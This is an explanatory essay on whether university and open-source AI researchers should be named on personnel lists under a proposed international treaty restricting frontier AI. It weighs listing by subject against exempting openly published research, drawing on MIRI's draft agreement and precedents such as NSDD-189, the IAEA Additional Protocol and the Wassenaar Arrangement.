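# Should academic and open-source AI researchers be on treaty personnel lists?

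## What a treaty personnel list is, and why university and open-source researchers are a hard case

A treaty personnel list is a register of named individuals that a state gives to inspectors under an international agreement, or that the inspectors compile themselves. In AI, the idea is part of a wider debate about whether governments should jointly limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some researchers expect unrestrained development to end in artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and doubt that anyone could control it. An agreement to prevent this would need some way to check that no party was continuing in secret. Governments could count chips, inspect data centres and keep track of the people who know how to build such systems. To track people, they would have to decide whom to list. Engineers at the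 large AI companies are the obvious candidates, but it is much less clear whether a list should include university researchers, students and contributors to freely available AI projects.

No AI agreement had a personnel list as of December 2026. Governments had agreed on much less. In September, China and the United States agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary announced that both wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have issued a nonbinding call for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc,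 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Verification is still largely a research subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanisms of varying maturity and calls for more research and testing before anyone settles on practical arrangements.

The debate about lists rests on draft agreements and on precedents from other fields, such as weapons inspection and export control. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

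### What inspectors would do with the names

Any such agreement needs a verification authority, a body that checks whether the parties comply. Part of its work could depend on people instead of machines, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls personnel-based verification. This approach relies on the difficulty of getting a large group to keep a secret, and its three tools are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. All three work better if the authority knows who the relevant people are.

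A personnel list would help inspectors most clearly with interviews. They could choose whom to interview instead of accepting the witnesses a government puts forward, and could compare the answers of people whose accounts should match. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for such interviews, since its verification annex gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility.

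A list that the authority keeps up to date would also show changes of employer. One specialist in training large models moving from a company to a government institute means little. If a dozen do so within a few months, and the institute has no known need for them, an inspector has a reason to ask why. Inspectors can also ask where someone went when that person stops appearing at work, at conferences and on papers, but only if they already had the name.

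A list can also be used to help researchers, since the people running any programme to help them have to know whom to contact. Researchers cannot obey a rule they have not heard of, so Scher and colleagues would have each state set up an agency to stay in touch with people working near the forbidden areas and explain where the limits lie. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in contact with foreign colleagues.

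It is unclear how well the adversarial uses would work. Baker and colleagues rate personnel-based methods as cheap and available at short notice, but of uncertain reliability, because accomplices may lie convincingly and a violator may share the secret with only a few carefully vetted people.

### Listing, monitoring and restricting

People debating personnel lists often conflate three measures that a treaty could adopt separately. Listing means recording a person's name, employer and perhaps field of work in a register. Monitoring means continuing to check what that person does. Restricting means banning certain research by law, whoever does it.

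Listing might only require a researcher to confirm their employer once a year and answer an inspector's questions. Monitoring can be much more intrusive. The 28 mechanisms that Scher catalogues include software on work devices that inspectors oversee, secured workplaces without personal phones, registration of research plans in advance and review of results before publication. These would apply to "high-risk" organisations and researchers, a label that covers people whose legal work resembles banned research. Restriction is more severe still, and Scher thinks the penalties for doing banned research could plausibly include prison.

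A personnel list and a research ban can cover different people. An engineer who once trained large models and now teaches undergraduates could be on a list even though nothing they teach breaks a rule. A ban on some line of research would also bind a professor who is not on any list. Leaving academics off the list would therefore not exempt them from the ban, and adding them would not by itself prohibit any of their research.

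The objection that a treaty would stop scientists from pursuing and publishing their ideas is mainly about restrictions, and it has much less force against a list that only records names. Other objections do apply to the list itself: researchers would lose privacy, students might avoid a field that puts them on a government register, and, most importantly, a government might use the register against its critics. Supporters of strict agreements take this last danger seriously. Scher warns that verification tools without adequate safeguards could be used for political repression and to suppress legitimate research, and Scher and colleagues include the tracking of researchers among the parts of their own plan that are open to authoritarian abuse.

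One measure could also easily slide into the next. The article on research verification in the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for interviews with researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas, and for monitoring of their employment status. It creates no named register, but both measures would require some sort of list. A sister version of that text, *Article IX*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the monitoring to researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", which would mean tracking their movements as well as their jobs. Someone who accepts a list of employers might not accept a record of movements, so a treaty would have to specify which it meant.

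### Computing power, methods and openness

Whether academics belong on a list depends partly on how AI improves. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that repeatedly adjusts those numbers to fit data. Its size is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement cites an estimate that, as of 2025, about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the earliest being OpenAI's GPT-4.

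A treaty can set a compute threshold, which is a quantity of FLOP or of chips above which its rules apply. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP, forbid those above 10²⁴, and move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) into a monitored facility. MIRI says in a footnote that a well-funded university lab owns about 16 H100s. A limit at that level would leave most university groups just under the threshold, so the authority would not monitor their machines.

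That matters mainly because better models also come from algorithmic progress, meaning improved methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier estimates, put the historical saving at a factor of three each year. If the trend held, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, an 81-fold reduction. Some ideas bring a large saving all at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven on the same estimates, equal to nearly two years of progress.

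A small group can develop a method and spread it by publishing a paper. The concern for a treaty would be frontier-relevant methods, which are techniques that make the most capable general-purpose models stronger or cheaper to build. People on different sides of this debate disagree about how many of these methods still come from outside the big companies.

Open-weight models also need to be distinguished from open-source projects. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the code and data behind it. An open-source project publishes its code, often along with its data and weights, and may take contributions from outsiders. An open-weight model can come from an ordinary company with a payroll and a legal department, while an open-source project may have neither.

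### The people in question

University staff are easy to find, because they sign their papers and departments list them on websites, but declaring them is awkward. A professor may hold a chair in one country, advise a start-up in another and spend a day a week in a company's laboratory, and it is not clear which of the three should report the name. If all three do, inspectors have to notice that the entries refer to one person, and if each leaves it to the others, the professor is not listed at all.

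Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for whatever part of cross-border work happens on its territory. That is a sensible rule for conduct, but it does not settle who keeps the file on a person.

University researchers also leave on schedule, as doctoral students graduate, postdoctoral contracts run out, sabbaticals begin and visitors go home at the end of term. A list drawn up in the autumn would be out of date by the following summer. An inspector may reasonably take an interest when a company engineer changes jobs, but inspectors who followed up every university departure would spend most of their time on people who had finished a degree. Academics also drop a subject, or stop publishing for two years, for reasons unrelated to secret projects.

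Students are difficult to classify because many have no employment contract, and the line between learning a subject and working in it may be unclear. Visiting researchers belong to a home institution abroad, possibly in a state outside the treaty. The host country or the home country might declare them, or neither might.

Non-profit research institutes look more like companies, since they employ people and know who works for them. But their published work often has outside collaborators, whom a declaration built from staff records would miss. Even the largest developers have such collaborators. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers for three well-known models, excluding listed external collaborators, and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The exclusion hardly matters for their purpose, which was to show how many potential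 whistleblowers a project has, but it would matter a good deal for a register because academics would be listed as external collaborators.

Volunteers are the hardest group. Someone who sends improvements to a public code repository may use a pseudonym, live anywhere and have an unrelated job, so no employer can declare them. The project's maintainers might do it, but they are often volunteers themselves and may know a contributor only by username. Scher expects an agreement to require individuals who pose a significant risk, as well as organisations, to declare themselves. To comply, a volunteer would have to know that the rule exists and judge correctly that it applies to them. A state could not solve this problem by listing everybody. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, had 8 million users in April 2025, and very few of them can have anything to do with frontier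 AI.

Employees of companies that release open weights, such as Meta with Llama 3 or the Chinese firm DeepSeek, are no harder to list than those of a company that keeps its models private. Scher names DeepSeek alongside OpenAI among the established organisations that a verification authority would already know about. Outsiders who download the weights and build on them are harder to list. "Open" is therefore a poor criterion for deciding who goes on a list, since it covers both a large firm's salaried engineers and people with no connection to the firm.

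Scher puts "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers" in a separate class of possible violators, and expects them to advance slowly, or through some wholly new approach to AI, if they advance at all. This is a fairly low estimate of the threat, though Scher favours restrictions. Academics remain in the discussion because a new approach might need little computing power and so escape any check on chips.

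### Three positions

Some would list people by what they work on, not where they work, so that a professor and a company engineer with the same expertise are treated the same. Others would exempt research meant for open publication, much as the fundamental research exclusion in US export law exempts such results from licensing. A third group would not list academic and open-source researchers by name, and would track computing power and institutions instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board leans towards tracking computing power in *Verification of Frontier AI*. It favours a reporting system that would at first cover only large training runs, and its four routes to verification (audits, software, hardware and whistleblower protection) do not include a register of researchers.

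Much of the disagreement between these camps is about facts. They dispute whether university labs and open-weight projects can still produce methods that matter at the frontier, and whether officials can in practice tell publishable research from dangerous research early enough to be useful. It is also uncertain whether listing academics would lead inspectors to hidden work that they could not find by tracking chips and money or through whistleblowers, and how much listing would harm universities, and foreign students in particular. Better evidence could narrow all of these disagreements, but it would not settle how much damage to open science a given reduction in risk is worth.

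## The case for listing researchers by what they work on, wherever they work

A better training method works equally well whoever invented it. If a doctoral student publishes a way to train a model with half the computation, a company or a government running a secret project can use it the next day. Supporters of listing by subject conclude that a treaty should cover people based on what they work on, regardless of whether a university or a company pays them. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in US law, which already treats nuclear weapons research this way. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

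Nuclear history also shows how much one scientific paper can matter. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold their results before the Manhattan Project existed. Probably the most important withheld paper showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Their programme might have gone differently if the paper had been published. But the physicists withheld their results voluntarily, without any register of names, and the basic science behind the bomb was already public.

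### Why supporters want to restrict research at all

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but favour them because algorithmic progress would force inspectors to search for smaller and smaller clusters of chips, until even ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. On this reasoning, restricting a fairly small group of researchers is less intrusive than watching everyone's computer.

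They also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the neural-network approach behind today's models. Their examples include brain-inspired systems and the older kind of AI that follows hand-written rules. A university department could easily house such work, which might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

For chip manufacturing, the draft's commentary suggests that states might monitor semiconductor companies instead of individual engineers, because a few rogue engineers could not build a chip factory by themselves. Individuals matter more in algorithm research because a few rogue researchers might well make progress alone. That reasoning applies to academics at least as much as to company staff.

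### Would an exemption become a refuge?

If a treaty bound companies but exempted universities, a company that could no longer study cheaper training methods could pay a university to do it, then hire the students when they graduated. A government that wanted to continue in secret could move its researchers to a campus and describe their work as basic science. The MIRI draft would close these routes by forbidding states to fund, host or supervise banned research. Scher and colleagues say the list of forbidden activities is long because people might split a project between countries. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in another to operate chips in a third. Splitting a project between a company and an exempt university would present the same problem.

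The risk that research will move to campuses is a strong argument against exempting universities from a ban, but a weaker one for listing academics. If the ban covers everyone, work that moves to a campus is still illegal, and the only advantage of moving is that inspectors ask fewer questions. Scher expects criminal penalties to cut effort on frontier research to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level, though this estimate is speculative. If most researchers obey the ban, few will try to move their work to a campus.

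Inspectors could also catch much of this movement by tracking company researchers who left for universities, without listing every academic. They would miss people who had always been academics, so the case for listing those people depends on whether they can do dangerous work without industry's help. Scher cites mixed evidence on this. Small clusters were enough to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale.

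### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the November 2025 version of the MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research, with no exception for universities. The most important for universities is work on training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computation required. The draft also restricts training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or that aim to evade the compute thresholds. The other two kinds are advances in chip manufacturing and better chip designs. A division of the verification authority, with a representative from each member state, would classify this research as either controlled, which states must monitor, or banned, which they must prevent "by any entity".

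States must not assist or share banned research either, and the examples of assistance include supervising, teaching and publishing it. Those activities are most of what a university does. A professor who never ran an experiment could still break the rule by supervising a thesis on a banned topic. The duty formally falls on states, so national laws would have to turn it into rules for individual lecturers. The restricted categories cover only improvements and advances, so a course on methods already in textbooks would probably remain legal.

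The same division could also move the boundary by changing the definitions as the field developed, and researchers could ask it for a ruling or a change. A doctorate takes several years, so a student might start on a permitted topic and find it banned halfway through.

### Two versions of the rules

An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was considerably broader. The table shows how the two versions would apply to some ordinary university lab projects and the people working on them. "Restricted" here means controlled or banned.

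| The lab's work | Online version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| A new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) that saves 5% of training computation | Restricted, because it improves efficiency | Probably unrestricted, because the saving is not dramatic |
| A way to train models on a gaming PC | Restricted | Unrestricted, unless it dramatically cuts the computation needed for general-purpose AI or helps people escape monitoring |
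| A reasoning system that does not use machine learning | Restricted, however modest | Restricted only if it advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
| A model that reads medical scans | No express permission in the article, so the answer depends on whether the method would also improve frontier models | "Permitted and encouraged", provided it does not advance general capabilities |
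| Staff who work near restricted topics | Inspectors may follow their jobs and whereabouts | Inspectors may follow their jobs |

The full treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, defines the methods used to create frontier models to include network designs, optimisers, data selection and training algorithms, so the 5% optimiser falls under the online version. The definition excludes techniques such as prompting, which leave a model's parameters unchanged. Many machine-learning departments work almost entirely on the methods it covers. Under the online version, a lab would need to clear much of its ordinary research with the authorities, and might have to stop some of it.

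The November version would allow most of that work, and it expressly permits building medical or robotics models. A group that studies training methods would be less secure, because it may not know whether a saving is "dramatic" until it has run the experiment. The commentary by Scher and colleagues is also broader than their article. It describes a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, which would cover the 5% optimiser after all. Officials would have to decide whether to follow the article or the commentary.

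A narrower ban would not necessarily shorten the list. Article IX also covers people who work in areas adjacent to restricted research, and developing a modest optimiser is very close to developing a dramatic one. The November version would let the modest optimiser's developer continue, but inspectors might still want to interview them and know who employs them.

### Whom inspectors would follow

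Neither version of Article IX names a list, but its interviews and employment checks presuppose one. They apply according to a researcher's past or present topics, whatever the type of employer, so the article in effect lists researchers by subject. Because it sets no time limit on past work, a professor could be covered for research that was legal when it came out, and remain covered after moving to another field.

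The verification authority could also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. The draft's examples are former AI research organisations and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A university AI institute that had switched to medical applications might fit both descriptions. All of these measures are optional for the authority.

The two versions differ on who would supply the interviewers and auditors. Under the online *Article IX*, they would come from a new international agency. In the November version, they would come from the United States and China, and a researcher's home state could oversee the interview. A university in Canada or India would then be answering questions from two foreign governments.

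Each state would also have to set penalties and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Academics would especially need such a channel, because a lab may stumble on a banned method during an open-ended project and would need to know what to do with it. The penalties could be severe. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

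### Registering plans and reviewing results

Scher gives more detail on how states could check compliance but leaves open which research they should ban. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established organisations that generally obey the law, and the rogue academics and poorly resourced researchers mentioned earlier. The high-risk label could also apply to people because they had the expertise and resources for banned research, so a professor could receive it without breaking the law.

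High-risk researchers would declare themselves to the authority and might then have to register their research plans before starting. Scher thinks software could screen the plans with little delay. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also make violations harder to excuse, since anyone doing banned work would either have been cleared by mistake or have bypassed the system. Universities already have ethics boards that review experiments on people before they begin. But Scher concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict, and this is a bigger problem for exploratory work than for a clinical trial with a fixed protocol.

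The authority would also check results before publication. This would be a big adjustment for computer scientists, who sometimes work in public code repositories, and Scher accepts that this practice would have to change for high-risk work. In an open-source project, accepting a contribution effectively publishes it. Volunteers would have to wait for approval of each change or work in private, and the project would then no longer be open in the usual sense.

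Most of this burden would fall on people willing to comply. A rogue academic would not register, and for finding covert projects Scher relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher also rates highly inspecting the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. This could catch a banned method when someone tried to use it at scale, whether or not its inventor was on a list. It would not catch a method that people developed and used only on hidden chips.

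Lists of people may also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher expects these systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and possibly all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project now needs both experts and computing power. Once AI can do the experts' work, computing power will be enough, and inspectors will learn much less from knowing where every professor works.

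### The danger of repression

Besides the danger that a government could turn these tools on its critics, Scher acknowledges that well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by applying the rules badly. The paper offers some safeguards. A researcher's home country could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Software could review code and documents first, with human inspectors brought in only if it found signs of a violation.

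Home-state oversight protects researchers from foreign inspectors, but not from their own government. A scientist who wanted to report a secret state project could hardly do so with an official from that state in the room. Scher and colleagues address part of this problem with anonymous reporting channels, a ban on retaliation, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But those protections are for people who report violations of the agreement, so they would not help a dissident academic with nothing to report.

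Article X of the draft makes matters worse by having the verification authority give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, including registers, unfiltered. If the authority kept a list of researchers, both governments would have a copy, and their verification efforts would build on their intelligence services. A Chinese scientist who had left the country after a dispute with the government would have good reason to object. Article IX does call for as much confidentiality as possible, but only in reports to the agreement's governing council.

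Scher and colleagues argue that having no agreement is more dangerous, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, perhaps leaving between one and ten people in control of it. They also think shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse. Someone who shares their forecast may well prefer their treaty to no treaty. But states could adopt the chip controls and the research ban without a list of academics, so this comparison does not show that the treaty needs one.

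### Support outside MIRI, and a legal obstacle

The detailed rules described so far come from MIRI's researchers and from the website of a book by two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Support for banning superintelligence is much broader. Tens of thousands of people signed a call for a prohibition in late 2025, and Andrea Miotti (2026) argued for one on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Not all of them necessarily support personnel lists, since someone can want a ban without wanting to restrict research, or want to restrict research without wanting a register of academics.

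Alex Mark, who works outside the institute at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, who works at the institute, provide some support. They argue that a licensing system for powerful models would have to cover models from universities as well as industry, or it would miss some of the dangerous ones. Supporters of listing by subject apply the same reasoning to people.

But Mark and Scher also identify a serious legal problem in the United States. They consider classifying sensitive AI research sound policy, yet expect it to conflict with the First Amendment, which protects academic research and may protect commercial research less strongly. Courts presume that a government order stopping publication in advance is unconstitutional, and to defend one the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court blocked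 a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for such an order when the danger is still speculative.

US law may prevent a treaty from treating all researchers alike, because a professor could have a stronger claim to publish than a company engineer with the same result. A list that recorded only names and employers would largely avoid this problem, but a requirement to submit papers for approval would be much harder to defend.

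## The case for exempting research meant for open publication

Inspectors want a personnel list mainly to find work that a government or company is concealing, and a university group that puts its papers, code and trained models online conceals very little. Supporters of an exemption would therefore leave out researchers who plan to publish their results, even if they work on subjects important to frontier AI, and list only people whose results stay private.

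The exemption would depend on whether researchers publish their results, so a company team that published everything would qualify, but a professor working under a confidentiality agreement with a chip maker would not. In practice, it would mostly benefit academics and open-source contributors, because they build their careers and projects by publishing.

### Open work declares itself

A typical machine-learning paper gives its authors' names and employers and describes what they did. An inspector who wanted to know who was working on cheaper training methods could start with the literature, which would often be more current than a register that governments update once a year. Open-source projects reveal even more, since their repositories usually keep a dated record of every change, although some contributors use pseudonyms.

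Inspectors could still read published research and build their own index of authors. But an exemption would free researchers from the duties that come with an official register, such as confirming their employer every year and answering an inspector's questions.

But papers often appear months after the work, and authors choose what goes into them. A professor could regularly publish harmless papers while helping a secret project at weekends, and the papers wouldn't reveal it. People also change their minds about publishing, especially when a result turns out to be worth money. A treaty could deal with some of this by withdrawing the exemption from anyone who takes on confidential AI work, or whose results remain unpublished after, say, a year. Checking for this would bring back some of the paperwork that the exemption would save.

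### Scrutiny from outside the companies

Governments that want to regulate AI need advice from people who understand it and do not work for the companies that build it. Such people are becoming scarcer. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and his co-author Bharat Chandar describe colleagues leaving posts at prestigious universities, including the authors' own, Stanford and the University of Texas. Those who join the companies can use models months ahead of anything public. According to the essay, AI agents at OpenAI now do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works. Frazier and Chandar worry that society will lose the expertise to govern what the companies build.

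A treaty's verification authority would also need outside experts who could tell a dangerous training method from a harmless one, and it would rely on published measurements of algorithmic progress to decide how fast to lower its compute thresholds. If open research declined sharply, the authority would have to get its experts and measurements from the companies it was inspecting.

Frazier and Chandar are writing about recruitment, though, and a list would worsen that problem only if it made university work less attractive than company work. A list covering both might not, since anyone who left a university to avoid being listed would also be listed at the company.

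### Scientific freedom in international law

Scientific freedom has a legal basis in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty whose Article 15(3) commits states to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China ratified the Covenant in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the Covenant binds China but not the United States, the two countries that would supply the inspectors under the November 2025 MIRI draft.

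According to *The origin and contested meaning of freedom*, the UN committee that oversees the Covenant essentially ignored the clause for decades, until 2020, perhaps because a separate treaty on civil and political rights already covered freedoms such as expression and association.

In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets Article 15 of the covenant it monitors. The Committee holds that researchers should be free from undue influence on their judgement, help to set the aims and methods of their work, and cooperate with colleagues abroad. They also have, in principle, a right to publish their results. The Committee extends the same right to "citizen science", or research by ordinary people, which would include volunteers who contribute to open-source AI.

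A state may limit research if it does so by law, for the general welfare in a democratic society, and in a way compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee takes this to require proportionality, meaning that the state must choose the least restrictive measure that would achieve its aim, and the burden must not outweigh the benefit. Limits on the content of research carry a "strict burden of justification".

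A government could defend a bare register more easily on these terms than a ban or a publication review, but the register could still fail the test of necessity. If inspectors could find hidden projects just as well by tracking chips, and this intruded less on researchers, a state would have to track chips instead. If tracking chips was not enough, the register might pass, so the legal answer depends partly on how much a list would help inspectors.

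General comments do not bind states. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that this one's effect depends on its legitimacy.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has more specific advice, which is also non-binding. Its *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which member states adopted in November 2017, covers researchers in any kind of organisation and students who contribute to research. It calls for states to encourage the publication of data, methods and software along with results. Under it, any restrictions on publishing should be "strictly minimized", and researchers should have them in writing and know how to find out whether a restriction applies to them and how to appeal. A treaty that combined a list with publication review could meet these conditions, but it would need a quick appeals procedure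 because AI results can go out of date within months.

Both texts support exempting open research better than they support exempting universities, because neither gives academics a better claim than company scientists. UNESCO's recommendation applies whatever the employer's legal status, and the Committee accepts that businesses do a significant share of research.

### The American rule of 1985

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, partly through open science. A study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication. The White House (1985) cited the study in a directive that September, but warned that closer ties between government, universities and industry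 might create a bigger problem later.

The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 189* (NSDD-189, 1985) defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control, the government must use classification, and the funding agency must consider whether classification is needed before it awards the money. Researchers then know from the start whether their work is open or secret. A doctoral student would not have that assurance under a treaty whose definitions could change halfway through a degree.

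If governments applied this rule to AI, most research would be open, and the people doing it would have no special duties. A government that thought a project too dangerous to publish would have to classify it, and the people working on it would need security clearances. The clearance process would give officials their names without registering anyone who did open research. The measures that Scher describes for high-risk researchers, such as registering plans and submitting results for review, would restrict unclassified work, which the directive mostly does not allow.

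The directive's protection has always had limits. It covers only federally funded research, so it doesn't protect a volunteer with an unrelated day job or a laboratory funded entirely by company gifts. Restrictions in US statutes also override it. Soon after its release, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

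There is no public sign that any president has revoked NSDD-189. *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (Aftergood, 2008) reported that the Defense Department reaffirmed it in June 2008, after complaints that restrictions on unclassified research had grown since the attacks of September 2001. A later department memorandum, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as nearly identical to the 2008 reaffirmation, called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when security required control.

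These reaffirmations are more than a decade old, however, and a president can withdraw a directive without Congress. The current administration may want changes. In its August 2026 science and technology strategy, the White House called for new ways to safeguard American research (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). Treaty negotiators could fairly cite NSDD-189 as long-standing US policy but could not count on it to last. The fundamental research exclusion in export law applies a similar idea to licensing and has its own legal basis.

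### Research exclusions in other agreements

Several international agreements also exempt some research. Their rules concern activities and technology, so they don't settle who belongs on a list of people, but they show which research governments have been willing to exempt.

The closest precedent comes from nuclear inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. After Iraq's violations came to light in 1991, the agency's member states negotiated the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. At the end of 2025, 144 states had such a protocol in force (IAEA, 2026).

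Under the protocol, a state declares research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if the work involves no nuclear material. It describes the research and gives its location but does not name the scientists. Article 18 excludes "activities related to theoretical or basic scientific research", along with medical and agricultural applications, among others. A physicist working on nuclear theory would have nothing to declare, but a university group developing a better way to enrich uranium would come under the protocol even if it planned to publish everything.

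The negotiators disagreed about how far this duty should reach beyond governments. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), Germany objected that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear activities, and that most of these needed no registration or licence. Japan warned that states could not guarantee the accuracy of what private researchers told them. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop the requirement to report research that did not involve nuclear material.

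The negotiators eventually compromised. States must declare all fuel-cycle research that they fund, authorise or control. They must make "every reasonable effort" to declare other research, but only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain nuclear waste. Mexico feared that the phrase would create loopholes, while the chairman insisted that it meant a very serious effort. The IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement*, which covers 13 EU countries, follows this pattern. Its preamble also requires the agency to respect "the rights of individuals", wording that Germany had pressed for.

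Governments would have the same problem with open-source volunteers that Germany had. If the treaty required only reasonable effort, a state could describe the projects it knew about without promising that it had found every contributor.

The protocol also gives inspectors a limited power to ask for names. If they think that work outside a declared nuclear site might be connected with the site, they can request "the identity of the person or entity" doing the work. An AI treaty could copy this too. Inspectors who noticed an unexplained cluster of chips at a university could ask who was running it, without keeping records on every professor in the country.

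An exemption for basic research may be riskier in AI than in nuclear physics. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, so theory alone poses little immediate danger. In AI, a researcher can sometimes turn an idea into working code within days and test it on hardware their university already owns.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, does more to protect publication. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and its members write the agreed rules into their own law. The version that Global Affairs Canada publishes exempts technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research" from the controls. The Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) applies the same two exemptions to nuclear technology. The public-domain exemption is not limited to theoretical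 information, so a detailed training recipe could qualify once anyone was free to read and share it.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Article 3 largely excludes research and development. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report limits the exclusion to systems that "have not been made available for use" and whose testing has no potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Commission (2025) summarises it in the same way. A company's internal research can qualify as easily as a university's. Once people can use the resulting system, the convention in principle also applies to its design and development, so an open-weight project could lose its exemption on the day of release.

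The four rules therefore treat publication quite differently.

| Rule | What it leaves out | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Unclassified fundamental research | The research qualifies because scientists ordinarily publish work of that kind |
| IAEA protocol | Theoretical and basic research | None, so the state still declares applied fuel-cycle research |
| Wassenaar rules | Basic research and public-domain information | Technology becomes exempt once it is in the public domain |
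| Council of Europe convention | Research on AI systems not yet available for use | Releasing a usable system can end the exemption |

Only NSDD-189 and the Wassenaar rules favour openness as such, and both set limits on efforts to keep technology away from rivals.

### Would the same reasoning fit a halt?

The White House (1985) presented NSDD-189 as a response to widespread concern that efforts to keep sensitive technologies from "potential adversaries" could restrain the open exchange of fundamental science. Export controls allow some people to have a piece of knowledge and deny it to others. For example, an American firm can use a controlled design that a firm in a hostile country cannot buy. Once the design is published, a licence requirement cannot keep it from anyone, so exempting published information gives up little control. A government may also tolerate rivals reading its scientists'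 papers because its own industry reads them too.

An agreement to halt AI development would forbid everyone to build the systems in question, including companies in the country where the research took place, so the knowledge would be dangerous whoever held it. Suppose a student finds a way to train models with a third of the computation. Little changes if the student tells nobody, and if one company learns of it, inspectors have one more company to worry about. But if the student publishes, anyone training just below the treaty's compute threshold can match a model that used to need three times as much computation, and nobody can take the paper back. An intention to publish would therefore be a reason to watch researchers more closely, and an exemption for open research would cover the work that spreads furthest.

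This argument against exempting open research from a ban is hard to rebut. NSDD-189 does not help, because it lets the government classify research it considers too dangerous to publish.

The argument gives much weaker support for listing open researchers. Recording the student's name and university would not stop the paper, and the method would be public by the time an inspector visited. Only a ban or a review before publication could prevent the harm, and neither requires a list. A list might help officials warn people about the rules in advance, but they could do that through university departments.

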